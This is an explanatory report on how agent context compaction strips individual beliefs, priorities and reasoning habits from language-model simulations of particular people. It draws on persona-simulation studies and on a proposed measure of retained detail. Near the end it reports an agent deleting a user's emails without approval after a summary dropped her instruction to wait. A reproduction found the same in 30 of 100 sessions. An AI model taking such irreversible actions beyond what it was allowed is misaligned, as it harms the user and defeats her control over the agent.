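# Loss of individual detail in simulated people when agents compact their context

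## How agents compact their context, and where a simulated person is stored

A simulated person is a language model set up to think and answer as one particular real individual. The builder wants it to capture individual detail, meaning the beliefs, priorities and reasoning habits that make that person's answers differ from typical ones. Such a model can also work as an agent for hours or days, inside software (the agent scaffold) that feeds it text, runs its tools and manages its memory. A long run produces more text than fits in the context window, which is the maximum the model can take into account at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Most scaffolds handle the overflow by compaction, which replaces older history with something shorter, usually a model-written summary. A summary can keep enough information to continue the task but omit much of the detail that made the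 simulation resemble that person.

Suppose a laboratory simulates one of its alignment researchers, whose field is making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, and gives the simulation a problem that takes four days. The real researcher distrusts any result that rests on a single benchmark, and she prefers a small experiment that could refute an idea to a large one that could only support it. On Monday morning the simulation works that way too. By Thursday the scaffold has summarized the simulation's history six times. The list of finished experiments is still correct and the proposed next step is sensible, but nobody can tell from the task list whether the simulation would still abandon an idea after a bad result from one small experiment.

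One argument for simulating researchers is that few people do alignment work well, and a faithful imitation of one of them could run in many copies at any hour. Another is that it may be safer. Colleagues know how the real person reasons and what she cares about, so they may have better grounds for trusting an imitation of her than a system trained towards some measured objective. Both arguments assume that the imitation stays faithful. If it has turned into a generic assistant by the second day, it may still do useful work, but the original's character is no longer a reason to trust it.

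### The compaction loop

Agents compact their context partly because the window is limited and partly because models reason less well as their input grows, even when everything relevant is still in it. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites reported accuracy losses of 14 to 85 per cent from this second effect, which engineers call context rot. A scaffold could in principle summarize the full transcript afresh before every query, but this would be slow and expensive. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) estimates that with 800,000 tokens of history and a 100,000-token summary, one query would cost $13 on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. Deployed agents therefore keep the transcript in storage and work from the latest summary.

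Min and Chen (2026), in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, give the loop a notation. P is the fixed prompt, which contains the task and the system prompt (the standing instructions at the head of every call to the model). H(t) is the history that has built up since the last compaction, R(t) is the latest exchange, and M(t) is the summary that compaction number t produces. M(0) is empty. One turn of the loop then goes as follows:

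1. The agent works, and the scaffold appends each action and its result to the history.
2. The total passes a set limit, and the scaffold calls the compactor, which is the model and prompt, or the rule, that produces the shorter version.
3. The compactor reads the previous summary M(t−1) and the new history H(t), with P and R(t) alongside, and writes M(t).
4. The scaffold drops M(t−1) and H(t) from the context. The agent goes on from P, M(t) and R(t), with P and R(t) word for word as before.

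From then on, M(t) is the only record of H(t) that the model receives, and it is also used to produce M(t+1). In the four-day case, the agent's only record of Monday morning has been through six successive summaries by Thursday.

Chen and colleagues describe compaction as a prediction about what will be relevant later, which the compactor makes without access to the agent's future behaviour. For example, a simulated person's conviction about benchmarks may be irrelevant to Monday's work but decisive on Wednesday.

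How often an agent compacts its context depends on the limit that triggers compaction. Inspect, the framework the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses to test models, compacts by default at 90 per cent of the window, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives a default of 150,000 tokens for the company's threshold mechanism and a minimum of 50,000, while Chen and colleagues report that Anthropic recommends compacting at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens for some workloads. If each compaction leaves 10,000 tokens in the context, an agent with a limit of 150,000 compacts six times in roughly 850,000 tokens of work. With a limit of 20,000 and 5,000 tokens left each time, it would compact more than fifty times over the same work.

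Navid (2025), in *Automatic context compaction*, demonstrates the loop by having Claude process five customer-support tickets with a deliberately low limit of 5,000 tokens. The first compaction condenses 15 messages into a page of notes, and the model's input falls from 5,661 tokens to 2,087. M(1) contains the full tracking number from the first ticket. M(2) contains only a remark that the customer reported a tracking number as invalid, which is reasonable because the ticket was closed by then.

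Navid's run also departs from the notation in a way that matters for simulating a person. The instructions were in the first user message, and the scaffold replaced the entire message history with the summary, so from then on the agent had only the compactor's paraphrase of its instructions. The treatment of recent turns also varies. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a way to keep them verbatim when the developer requests each compaction, but under the threshold mechanism the developer has to pause the run and put them back. Inspect's summary mode detects an existing summary and summarizes only what came after it.

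### Kinds of compactor

Tirmazi and colleagues sort compactors into two classes. A selection algorithm keeps some of the existing items and deletes the rest, while a generation algorithm may write anything that fits the budget. They classify truncation as selection by age. In practice, four kinds of compactor are worth distinguishing.

| Kind | What the model has in place of the older history | Examples |
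|---|---|---|
| Model-written summary | New text, usually under set headings | Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), Gemini CLI (Google's), Inspect's summary mode |
| Truncation | Nothing; only the newer messages remain | LangChain's message trimmer, Inspect's trim mode |
| Selection by type or score | The surviving items, sometimes with placeholders for the rest | Inspect's edit mode, LLMLingua (which deletes low-information tokens) |
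| Provider-native compaction | A block that the model provider's own server returns | OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming interfaces |

Many agents combine compaction methods. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, first compresses bulky tool outputs and summarizes the context only if that does not free enough room. OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, can also both prune old tool outputs and summarize.

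The older trade-off between cutting and summarizing still holds. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a guide since archived, says that trimming never reinterprets a fact but forgets abruptly. Summaries reach further back, at the risk of losing a detail or introducing a mistake that affects everything after it. Rule-based methods also pose a problem for simulated people. Inspect's edit mode first clears the model's thinking (the reasoning text it writes before acting) from older turns, then removes tool results. By default it keeps the thinking from only one recent turn. Older thinking is probably the least harmful thing to lose in a coding agent, but in a simulation, thinking is where a person's reasoning habits are most likely to show. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a rule that by default clears only tool results, oldest first, and leaves a placeholder in place of each.

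Another problem with provider-native compaction is that the operator may be unable to read the result. OpenAI returns an encrypted item, which it describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so an operator has to question the agent to check whether the researcher's distrust of single benchmarks was kept. Anthropic's version returns readable text, but under the newer of its two mechanisms, the server signs the summary and rejects altered copies, as AWS's *Compaction* explains for Amazon's cloud customers. The operator therefore has to add missing details in a later message or request a new summary with different instructions.

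One experiment suggests that different instructions may not be enough to preserve detail, even when they state exactly what the summary is for. Tirmazi and colleagues placed 15,000 items in the context of Anthropic's compaction service and told it that the summary would be used only to check whether a given item was in the set. After compaction, the answers were close to random guessing. A Bloom filter, a standard data structure for such checks, did far better at the same size, and a control run showed that compaction caused the errors. The experiment does not give a loss rate for simulated people, because 15,000 items is far more than any list of one person's convictions.

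### What compaction prompts ask for

Anthropic publishes the full default prompt of its threshold mechanism. The model has to write a summary that lets it keep making progress on the task once the raw history is gone. The only guidance on content is to include "anything that would be helpful, including the state, next steps, learnings etc." A developer can supply other instructions, but they replace the default completely, so a developer who writes only about the person removes the instruction to include the state of the work. AWS prints the same default for the older mechanism. For the newer one, it documents only the option to replace the prompt with up to 16,384 characters of text, which a classifier screens first.

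Claude Code's summaries have more clearly defined contents. According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, they keep the user's requests and intent, key technical concepts, the files involved with important snippets, errors and their fixes, pending tasks and current work, but drop full tool outputs and intermediate reasoning. Inspect's default is similar, with a task overview, the current state, important discoveries, next steps and any other context to preserve. Min and Chen collected 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and found that 21 include instructions to record decisions or next steps. Codex's prompt, for instance, lists "What remains to be done (clear next steps)".

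All of this is task state, meaning the goals, results so far, open steps and files that the agent needs to keep working. None of the three lists from Anthropic and UK AISI has a heading for what the agent believes or how it tends to reason. Coding tools don't need one. A summary can still include a conviction as a "learning" or as the reason for a decision, but that depends on the compactor's judgement, and compactors prioritise continuity of the task.

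### Four places to store a person

How much compaction matters depends on where the information about the simulated person is stored. Compaction does not change the model's weights, which hold what the model learned in training. For a well-known author, that may include decades of published opinion, but for an obscure researcher it may be next to nothing unless someone trains the model further on her writings.

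The scaffold places a description of the person, called the persona block, in the system prompt. The block is part of P, so every compaction preserves it word for word unless a fault in the scaffold deletes it. Because it takes up room in every call to the model, it is kept short compared with what is known about the person.

Readers can easily believe that a simulation has a persona block when it does not. A description of the researcher in the first user message would survive in Inspect, which preserves both system and input messages, but would have been paraphrased in Navid's run. After compaction, Claude Code reloads the system prompt, the standing instruction file CLAUDE.md and the agent's saved notes. But it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of those notes, whichever comes first, so a long description of a person would be cut off. It does not reload its list of available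 skills (packaged instructions that the agent can load on demand), so the agent would no longer see a persona stored in a skill it had not yet used.

The source record is the material about the real person from which the simulation comes, such as interviews, writings and survey answers. It stays intact on disk however often the scaffold compacts the context. But the agent benefits from it only by reading it, and every passage it reads enters the history, where the next compaction treats it like any other tool output. Chen and colleagues point out that external stores lose nothing but leave the agent to decide what to fetch, and that this easily goes wrong when fragments are noisy or similar. Simulating a person adds a further difficulty, because an agent with no trace of an unusual view left in its context has little reason to look for it.

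The run history is everything the agent has said, done and read since the run began. It is the only one of the four places that scaffolds compact by design. It contains passages borrowed from the source record, along with thoughts the simulated researcher formed during the run that no interview covers, such as why she gave up an approach on Tuesday or which of two anomalies she found more interesting. After compaction, the run's full transcript usually remains in storage but is no longer in the model's context.

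So whether the simulation keeps the researcher's preference for small, decisive experiments depends on an early and perhaps casual choice about where to store it. If the preference is in the persona block, the model's context contains the same sentence on Thursday as on Monday. If the agent read about it in an interview on Monday morning, it remains on Thursday only if each of six successive summaries included it.

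### Measuring what is left

To compare such arrangements one needs a number, and the raw score of a simulation is a poor one. Suppose the real researcher has answered 100 questions, and the score is how many of her answers the simulation matches. A model that knows nothing about her will match a good many, because on most questions she thinks what most people in her field think. The retained share takes that part out:

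retained share = (score after compaction − score with no person supplied) / (score before compaction − score with no person supplied)

The retained share is the fraction of the gain from knowing the person that remains after compaction, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Suppose the model matches 50 answers without information about the person, 70 with it before any compaction, and 62 after the first compaction. The retained share is then (62 − 50) / (70 − 50), or 0.6. Dividing 62 by 70 would give 89 per cent and make the loss look small. If the score falls to 54 after the sixth compaction, the retained share is 0.2, although the simulation still matches more than half of the person's answers.

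The three scores have to come from the same model and the same questions, marked the same way. The ratio is also noisy. With 100 independent questions, a score of 62 has a standard error of about 5, and since the denominator is only 20, that alone moves the retained share by about 0.25 in either direction. If knowing the person had raised the score only from 50 to 53, a single answer would change the retained share by about 0.33. Noise can push the retained share below 0 or above 1, but so can a real effect, such as a summary that gives the person opinions she does not hold. The score after compaction also reflects everything still in place, including the weights and any persona block, so a high retained share may mean that the summary preserved the person or that the model drew on those other sources.

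## What a record of a person contains, and how much one summary of it keeps

The retained share depends on which questions are used to measure it. Questions on which the researcher agrees with her field cannot show whether the summary kept anything specific to her. Anyone who runs or judges such a simulation therefore has to start with a written list of the individual details that must survive, each phrased in a testable way.

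### A twelve-item inventory

An inventory for the researcher in the four-day run might contain five beliefs with the probabilities she gives them, four priorities stated as trade-offs, and three reasoning habits. The right-hand column shows what an ordinary summary might keep of each.

| | Item | What a summary might contain instead |
|---|---|---|
| | **Beliefs** | |
| 1 | A result that rests on a single benchmark will fail on a second benchmark for the same ability: 60 per cent | Sceptical of benchmark results |
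| 2 | An effect found in a small model will still appear in one a hundred times larger: 35 per cent | Notes that findings may not scale |
| 3 | A model that passes every existing honesty test would still deceive its users in some untested situation: 85 per cent | Aware of the limits of honesty tests |
| 4 | By 2030, researchers will be able to tell from a model's internal activity alone whether it is lying: 15 per cent | Sees the reading of model internals as an open problem |
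| 5 | A second model that checks the first one's work will miss at least half of its deliberate deceptions: 30 per cent | Doubts that AI can check AI |
| | **Priorities** | |
| 6 | Runs a small experiment that could refute an idea before a large one that could only support it, even if the large one would make a better paper | Likes small experiments |
| 7 | Accepts a method that performs up to 10 per cent worse if she can explain why it works, but no worse than that | Values methods she can explain |
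| 8 | Delays publication by up to a month so that another laboratory can repeat the result, but no longer | Values replication |
| 9 | Gives up a day of computing to find out why a model did something odd, but not a week | Looks into anomalies |
| | **Reasoning habits** | |
| 10 | Before looking at a result, writes down which outcome would make her drop the idea | Works rigorously |
| 11 | When a result is better than she expected, looks for a fault in the measurement before looking for an explanation | Checked for measurement faults; found none |
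| 12 | When two explanations fit, looks for a case where they predict different things before collecting more data | Considered alternative explanations |

Every entry on the right except the fifth is true of her. A check for errors would find only that one, even though the summary leaves out almost everything that sets her apart.

A summary loses detail about a belief when it replaces a number with an adjective. If the researcher's doubt about a single-benchmark result is at 60 per cent, she spends a day repeating the result before she builds on it, whereas at 95 per cent she would ignore it. "Sceptical" describes her in both cases, so the summary no longer shows which she would do. The error could be worse for item 5, which says she is more confident in automated checking than most of her colleagues. A compactor that has just condensed four doubts may well record this as a fifth.

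The summary tends to keep what she wants and drop what she would give up for it. Item 8 is specific enough to determine whether she would publish on Friday or wait three weeks, but "values replication" isn't, because that is true of nearly every researcher. The summary also turns habits into general praise or records of past events. "Works rigorously" doesn't give the model a step to carry out. The entry for item 11 records Tuesday's work well enough for a coding agent, but nothing in it would lead the simulation to repeat the check after the next surprising success.

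An item is useful only if a typical colleague would answer differently from the person, so it helps to write the typical answer beside each item and strike out those where the two agree. Limits also matter because a tester can check them on both sides. With the limit of "up to 10 per cent worse" in item 7, a faithful simulation must accept a method that is 5 per cent worse and refuse one that is 20 per cent worse.

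### Whether the record contains such items

A summary can lose only what was in the source record, and ordinary interviews seem to contain few details of this kind. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, Su, Liu and Hu (2026) had a language model interview 46 adults for about an hour each. The model asked ten open questions on set subjects, including trade-offs, conflicts between values and how the person ranks their values, then three to five follow-up questions based on the person's own words. The participants then answered 25 dilemmas set in everyday scenes, most with three or four possible actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5 tried to predict their answers.

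GPT-5 reached an accuracy of 0.400 with the full transcript, 0.388 with only the interviewer's summary, and 0.392 with no information about the person. Predicting that each participant would give the most common answer among the others did slightly better, at 0.407. The confidence intervals are consistent with a gain from the interview of at most about three percentage points. Because the interview produced no measurable gain, these results can't show how much of that gain a summary keeps. The formula for the retained share gives (0.388 − 0.392) / (0.400 − 0.392), or −0.5, which is meaningless because the denominator is far smaller than the noise.

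Su and colleagues then looked for where the information was lost. They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each of the 453 wrong predictions on the 17 multiple-choice questions, together with the transcript, the person's real answer and GPT-5's reasoning. For 85 per cent of the errors, Claude found no passage that distinguished the person's choice from the alternatives. In most of those cases (60 per cent), the transcript contained something related but too general to show which answer the person would choose, and in the rest it contained nothing relevant. In the remaining 15 per cent, GPT-5 had overlooked usable evidence, failed to combine it or drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

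An auditor who knows the right answer can find evidence in hindsight, so Su and colleagues ran a second audit in which Claude did not see the answers or predictions. Claude found some relevant evidence in the transcripts for 52 per cent of the 782 combinations of person and question, but an explicit statement about the kind of situation in only nine. Where there was evidence, the option it favoured was the person's real choice 35 per cent of the time, while guessing the majority answer would have been right in 48 per cent of the same cases.

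Yet the transcripts did contain information about personality. With the follow-up questions added, GPT-5 named a participant's Myers-Briggs type (a popular scheme with 16 personality types) within two guesses 54.3% of the time, up from 32.6%. Su and colleagues conclude that such interviews "elicit traits, not decision policies". Even before anyone summarized them, the transcripts resembled the right-hand column of the inventory.

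The study is small, and language models did all the auditing, although a second model from another company agreed with 91 per cent of the labels on the wrong predictions. Answers to the dilemmas may also be hard to predict from any record. Five pairs of questions each posed the same trade-off in two different forms, and participants took the same side both times in only about a third of the pairs. A researcher who has published arguments about benchmarks for ten years has probably left firmer evidence of her policies, at least on that subject, than a volunteer leaves in an hour.

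A much larger record doesn't necessarily help. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) collected answers to more than 500 questions from each of over 2,000 people to build digital twins, as this literature usually calls simulated people. Each person's full persona is about 30,000 tokens long, and a summarized version is about 3,000. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, on subjects from political opinion to luxury goods, and compared their answers with their twins' answers.

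Each answer was scored by its distance from the real one, so a 6 in place of a 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 earns 0.833. Random answers earn 0.629 on this measure. Twins with the full persona averaged 0.748. Twins that knew only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance, and a model with no information about the person averaged 0.734. The full persona helped more with telling people apart. The correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones, calculated question by question, was 0.197 with the full persona, 0.145 with demographics and 0.080 with no information. A correlation of 0.2 is still a weak basis for trusting a simulation of one particular person.

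*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. Its revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The model then predicted their answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a standard US survey of attitudes and circumstances, after the researchers had removed questions that overlapped with the interview. It predicted 69.4 per cent of the answers correctly when given the interview transcript and 60.4 per cent when given only demographics.

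The difference from the other two studies is probably due partly to what the questions ask. Park and colleagues had Claude search 200 participants' interview transcripts for answers to the survey questions. A transcript contained the answer outright for 10.5 per cent of the questions, and contained or implied it for 41.4 per cent. Coverage was 70 per cent for facts and behaviour and 72 per cent for self-descriptions such as health and social class, but only 26 per cent for political attitudes and 24 per cent for social and moral ones. The interviews almost never contained these attitudes outright.

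The same participants also played five economic games for real money, deciding, for instance, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. No transcript showed directly how a person would play, but Claude found a basis for inferring it in about one case in twenty. Neither the interviews nor the surveys improved the predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.28 with the interview and 0.27 with demographics alone, and neither was better than predicting the average choice for everybody.

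A general interview contains a lot about a person's circumstances, less about her beliefs, and very little about how she would settle a trade-off. Items 6 to 9 in the researcher's inventory are the least likely to come up unprompted, so somebody will have to ask the person about them. Su and colleagues recommend using short scenarios structured like the decisions to be predicted, and asking what the person has done rather than what her ideals are.

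Their first step in that direction did not work. Twenty-six of the participants also answered four fixed questions, such as one about a rule they usually follow and a time they broke it. Accuracy was 0.394 with those answers and 0.402 with the adaptive follow-ups they replaced. For the researcher, the scenarios would have to be much closer to her work. An interviewer could describe two experiments she might run next week, ask which she would choose, and then raise the cost of that one until she changes her mind.

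A builder should therefore score the inventory both before and after the first compaction. If the simulation answers the trade-off questions no better with the record than without it before compaction, then compaction did not cause any poor answers to those questions afterward.

### What one summary keeps

Park and colleagues also tested the model with a summary in place of the interview, and with only a random fifth of the transcript. For personality, they correlated the model's predicted scores on the Big Five, the five traits psychologists use most often, with people's real scores.

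| What the model received | Survey answers matched | Big Five correlation | Interview's lead over demographics kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.73 | 0% |
| Short self-description by the participant | 59.7% | 0.75 | – |
| Interview with 80% removed | 67.1% | 0.80 | 74% |
| Bullet-point summary of the interview | 68.7% | 0.82 | 91% |
| Full interview | 69.4% | 0.83 | 100% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.86 | – |

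Using the summary lowered accuracy on the survey questions by 0.8 percentage points (confidence interval 0.6 to 0.9), with no clear loss on personality. The 91 per cent is not quite a retained share, because its baseline is a model given the person's demographics, while a retained share starts from a model given nothing about the person. The choice of baseline makes little difference here, since giving everyone the sample's most common answer matches 59.3 per cent of responses, and with that as the baseline the summary keeps 93 per cent of the gain.

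OpenAI's GPT-4o summarised each transcript as a list of labelled facts, such as the size of the town where the person grew up, the number of siblings and the number of marriages. Park and colleagues wanted to know whether the model was relying on what people said or on how they said it, so they designed the list to keep the content and remove the wording. The list was only about the person, whereas the summaries an agent writes during a run serve another purpose. The 91 per cent is therefore closer to a best case for compaction than to a typical one.

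It also doesn't apply to reasoning habits. A habit such as item 12 may show in how a person talks through a problem. These summaries left that out, and no question in the survey or the personality test would reveal the loss.

In the original version of the study, GPT-4o also made the predictions, and the results for 100 participants look similar. It matched 64.0 per cent of the survey answers when given the full interview, 63.4 per cent when given the summary and 62.0 per cent when given the transcript with 80 per cent removed. With 60 per cent removed, it matched 64.3 per cent of the answers, slightly more than with the full interview, so a test of this size cannot detect moderate losses. With all 1,052 participants, the loss from summarizing is clear, though small.

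Summaries of survey data have performed worse. In *Twin-2K-500*, GPT-4.1 mini reached 71.72 per cent accuracy with the full text of a person's earlier answers and 68.02 per cent with the summary. Whether that 3.7-point loss is serious depends on how the model would score with no information about the person. If it would score 60 per cent, the summary keeps about two thirds of the gain from the full text, compared with about a third if it would score 66 per cent. Toubia and colleagues compared their twins with random answers, which is too low a baseline to show how much of the gain the summary keeps.

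Keeping a summary alongside the full record may be worse than keeping the record alone. In the same tests, GPT-4.1 mini scored 70.48 per cent with the full answers in a structured format (JSON). When it received the summary as well, it scored 67.88 per cent, about the same as with the summary alone. The context still contained every answer, so if the difference is real, adding the summary lowered the score, perhaps because a fluent description of a person is easier to answer from than several hundred separate replies.

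Su and colleagues, citing three papers from 2026, describe the recent literature as showing that raw history works better than summaries and that structure matters more than volume. Of the three, *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) has the broadest comparison. Kinzinger and Hartmann simulated 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a household survey that has run for 41 years, and scored the simulations on 183 held-out questions. They tested three openly available models, each with and without explicit reasoning before the answer. When the models had all the available information about a person, a raw dialogue of past answers gave higher accuracy than a narrative summary in all six combinations.

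This report covers the other two papers only in outline, based on the claims in their titles. One is Pourtaheri and Zareei's *Behavioral History Outperforms Descriptions of the Person for LLM Synthetic Personas*. The other, by Ye, Deng and Candogan, is about extracting a structured persona from a transcript, a third option besides raw text and prose.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also found that more information about a person kept helping, but by less and less. They ranked the survey questions by how much people's answers varied, and three quarters of the ranked questions gave most of the benefit.

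A summary may lose less from an interview than from survey data, because people repeat themselves when they talk for two hours and a summary can drop much of that repetition before it drops a fact. A list of 500 survey answers contains little repetition, and a 3,000-token summary has room for only six tokens per answer, so it has to generalize. An inventory is closer to the survey data, since each of its 12 items appears once and no other item implies it.

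### What an average score can hide

Always choosing the most common answer scores 59.3 per cent on the survey, which is a reason to be careful with all the survey's averages. A typical participant gives the most common answer to about 89 of the 150 questions and some other answer to about 61. Her individual detail shows mostly in those 61, but the score counts all 150 equally.

Suppose that with the full interview the model matches 80 of the 89 common answers and 24 of the 61 unusual ones, for a total of 104 out of 150, or 69.3 per cent. With the summary, the model might answer more conventionally and match 84 of the common answers but only 19 of the unusual ones, for a total of 103, or 68.7 per cent. These are almost exactly the two scores that Park and colleagues report, yet in this invented case the model matches about a fifth fewer unusual answers with the summary than with the full interview.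 The same totals would also fit a loss of 10 of the 24 unusual answers, or of none.

The test with 80 per cent of the transcript removed hides a similar loss of detail. If a participant mentions a conviction in only one of her answers, a random cut of that size deletes it four times out of five. The simulation still kept 74 per cent of the interview's lead, because the model can often infer a survey answer from many different passages. One participant had been "on disability for about 17 years", which is enough to infer that she has no supervisor at work, and a person's politics may be evident in a dozen places. But the researcher's 10 per cent limit in item 7 appears only in the sentence that states it and can't be inferred from the rest.

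Park and colleagues report measures that are relevant to unusual answers. They asked the model the same questions without any information about a person, then looked at the answers that changed once it had some. With demographics, 49 per cent of the changed answers matched the participant's own. With the interview, 62 per cent did, and with the interview and survey together, 67 per cent. Rich records therefore move the model towards the individual, not just away from its default. These figures cover five kinds of simulation, but not the one built from summaries.

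Researchers could easily make the missing comparison with the same data by scoring a model given the full interview and a model given the summary, separately on the questions where a participant gave the most common answer and on those where she did not. Both scores are needed because a model that gave uncommon answers at random would do fairly well on the second group of questions and badly on the first.

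### When loss looks like exaggeration

A simulation that has lost detail may become a caricature of the person rather than a bland version. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to create 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the profile of one real participant in the European Social Survey, including their country and personal values. They then compared the synthetic respondents' answers to 15 attitude questions with those of the real participants.

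One can think of a person's answer as the sum of two parts:

answer = what people with this profile typically answer + what is particular to this person

Among the real participants, the profile accounted for 0.192 of the variation in answers. The remaining variation, about four fifths, came from the second part, which includes chance and mistakes as well as individual detail. Among the synthetic respondents, the profile accounted for variation equal to 0.617 of the human total with Gemini and 0.468 with GPT-5-mini, about two and a half to three times as much as among the people it described. Suchecki and Florès call this over-determination.

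The synthetic answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for a profile (0.59 and 0.55) than real people's answers did (0.44). They correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with the answers of the particular person behind the profile. Asking the model again did not recover the individual detail, because repeated answers added only 12 per cent of the variation that the profile leaves unexplained in real people.

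Suchecki and Florès withheld parts of the profile, which is the closest parallel to a summary that drops details. Without the three most influential attributes, about half of the variation due to the profile disappeared, and the models relied on a few of the remaining attributes. When only the most influential attribute was missing, the second most influential took its place for 13 of the 15 questions.

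Park and colleagues found a related pattern with a newer model and richer records. Simulated people held fewer combinations of views that don't usually go together than real people do. Correlations between answers to different questions were 2.83 times as strong as in real participants when the model had only demographics, 2.01 times with the interview, and 1.74 times with both the interview and the survey. More information reduced the exaggeration, which suggests that removing information would bring some of it back. Simulations based on short self-descriptions were an exception at 1.48 times, but they were also the least accurate, and Park and colleagues attribute the low figure to noise.

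Neither study measured exaggeration before and after a summary, so its role in compaction is an inference. In the researcher's case, "sceptical of benchmark results" would be one of the few cues left about her after compaction, and the model would apply it wherever it seemed to fit. Her 60 per cent in item 1 would become 90. In item 5, where she trusts automated checking more than her colleagues do, the simulated researcher would distrust it, because a sceptic would be expected to.

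A judge who asks whether the simulated researcher still doubts single-benchmark results will get an emphatic yes and may conclude that the summary preserved her. The judge will see the error only by asking for the probability and treating 90% as just as wrong as 30% when her real answer is 60%. Priorities and habits have no number, so the judge has to test them with a case beyond the point where she would stop following them. For example, the real researcher would leave alone an anomaly that would take a week to explain, but a caricature of her would investigate it.

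## What compaction drops during a run

Compaction during a run summarizes the work rather than the simulated person, so it will probably keep less detail about that person than a summary of an interview does. The closest evidence comes from experiments on users' standing instructions to agents, which also have to shape behaviour long after the user states them.

### Why a compactor has to guess

Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, set out the basic difficulty. Let H be a history and C(H) its summary. Because the summary leaves things out, two different histories can produce the same one:

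C(H₁) = C(H₂), although H₁ ≠ H₂

If a later question depends on something that differs between H₁ and H₂, the summary alone isn't enough to answer it. Suppose that on Monday the simulated researcher decides to accept methods that perform up to 10 per cent worse, provided she can explain them (item 7 of her inventory). A simulation of a more lenient colleague, doing the same work, sets the limit at 20 per cent. For both, the compactor writes "prefers methods that can be explained". On Wednesday, both simulations have to judge an explainable method that performs 15 per cent worse. The researcher would refuse it and her colleague would accept it, but if nothing else in the context distinguishes them, both simulations are working from the same information. A better model wouldn't help, because any answer it gives is wrong for one of them.

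Chai and colleagues conclude that a lossy summary can't be guaranteed to keep what later steps will need unless the compactor knows those needs in advance. Their argument doesn't establish the rate of loss or how large a summary would have to be, and it doesn't cover an agent that rereads the stored transcript.

Tirmazi and colleagues work out how small a summary can be after a single compaction. They treat the summary as a one-way message from a sender who has read the history to a receiver who learns the question only afterwards. They prove that the smallest summary that can answer a given set of questions at a given error rate is exactly as large as the shortest such message. If a person has n independent yes-or-no convictions, a summary that must answer any question about them without error has to distinguish 2ⁿ possible people, which takes n bits.

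Twelve such convictions need only 12 bits, less than two letters of text. Written out in full, with its numbers and limits, the researcher's inventory would take a few hundred tokens, which fits easily in a 10,000-token summary. The convictions are hard to preserve because the compactor has thousands of other details to choose from and no advance notice of those twelve questions.

Compaction seems to keep what the task needs next. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) suggest that constraints disappear because an agent can continue without them, though not correctly. The same applies to a simulated person's reasoning habits. For example, a researcher may have a rule that before each experiment she writes down which outcome would make her drop the idea, but the simulation can plan her next experiment without that rule. *You don't need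 long context* (2026) describes a similar experience in software work, where compaction can remove preferences that the user stated earlier, and the summary also has to cover follow-up work that nobody has requested yet.

Compaction often loses even the state of the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *CompAct-Bench* from 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three of its runs. They stopped a successful run of each task after a quarter, half or three quarters of its steps, and had each of 12 recent models cut the history to about a tenth of its length. The agent then continued from the summary, with no more steps than the original run had needed from that point. It succeeded 56.7 per cent of the time on average, and 68.5 per cent with summaries by the best compactor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Because the step limit was tight, some of the failed runs might have succeeded with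 more steps.

How much the agent lost depended on where its progress was stored. On web searches, success fell from 52.9 per cent after an early compaction to 34.6 per cent after a late one, while on coding tasks it rose from 64.0 to 86.1 per cent. The agent can reread finished code in its files, but evidence from a search exists only in the context. The simulated researcher's experiments also leave code and results on disk, but the doubt she formed about one of them on Tuesday is more like the search evidence. No file records her reasons unless someone has arranged for it.

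Some summaries also presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent then tended to stop too early. The same could happen to the probabilities in the researcher's inventory. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First Class Objects*, argue that compression discards exact numbers, exceptions and fine distinctions first and keeps the broad pattern. In their example, a summary lists a cancer drug as effective against several related enzymes but omits the measurements of how strongly it acts on each.

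The model's training can't fill most of these gaps, because the missing details are specific to one simulated person. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a similar problem with rules. Compaction did far more harm to local rules that models had no prior reason to follow than to norms they mostly follow anyway.

### An instruction that disappeared from an inbox

In February 2026, an agent working for a director of AI alignment at Meta reportedly began deleting her emails after a compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the situation in *Lost in Context Compaction*, using gpt-oss-120b, an openly available OpenAI model. They gave it an inbox of 460 emails and told it to review them all and suggest deletions, but "don't act until I tell you to". Once the context passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it and the agent continued from the summary. A scripted user then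 sent a phrase such as "Keep going", which did not approve any deletions.

Wang and colleagues took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction requiring approval in 75 sessions, and the agent violated it in 28 of those (37 per cent). Where the summary kept the instruction, the agent violated it in 2 of 25 sessions (8 per cent).

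In the other 47 sessions without the instruction, the agent deleted nothing. Anyone who judged these sessions by behaviour alone would have concluded that the instruction had survived. The loss of a simulated researcher's individual details can go unnoticed in the same way when she and a generic assistant would make the same choice.

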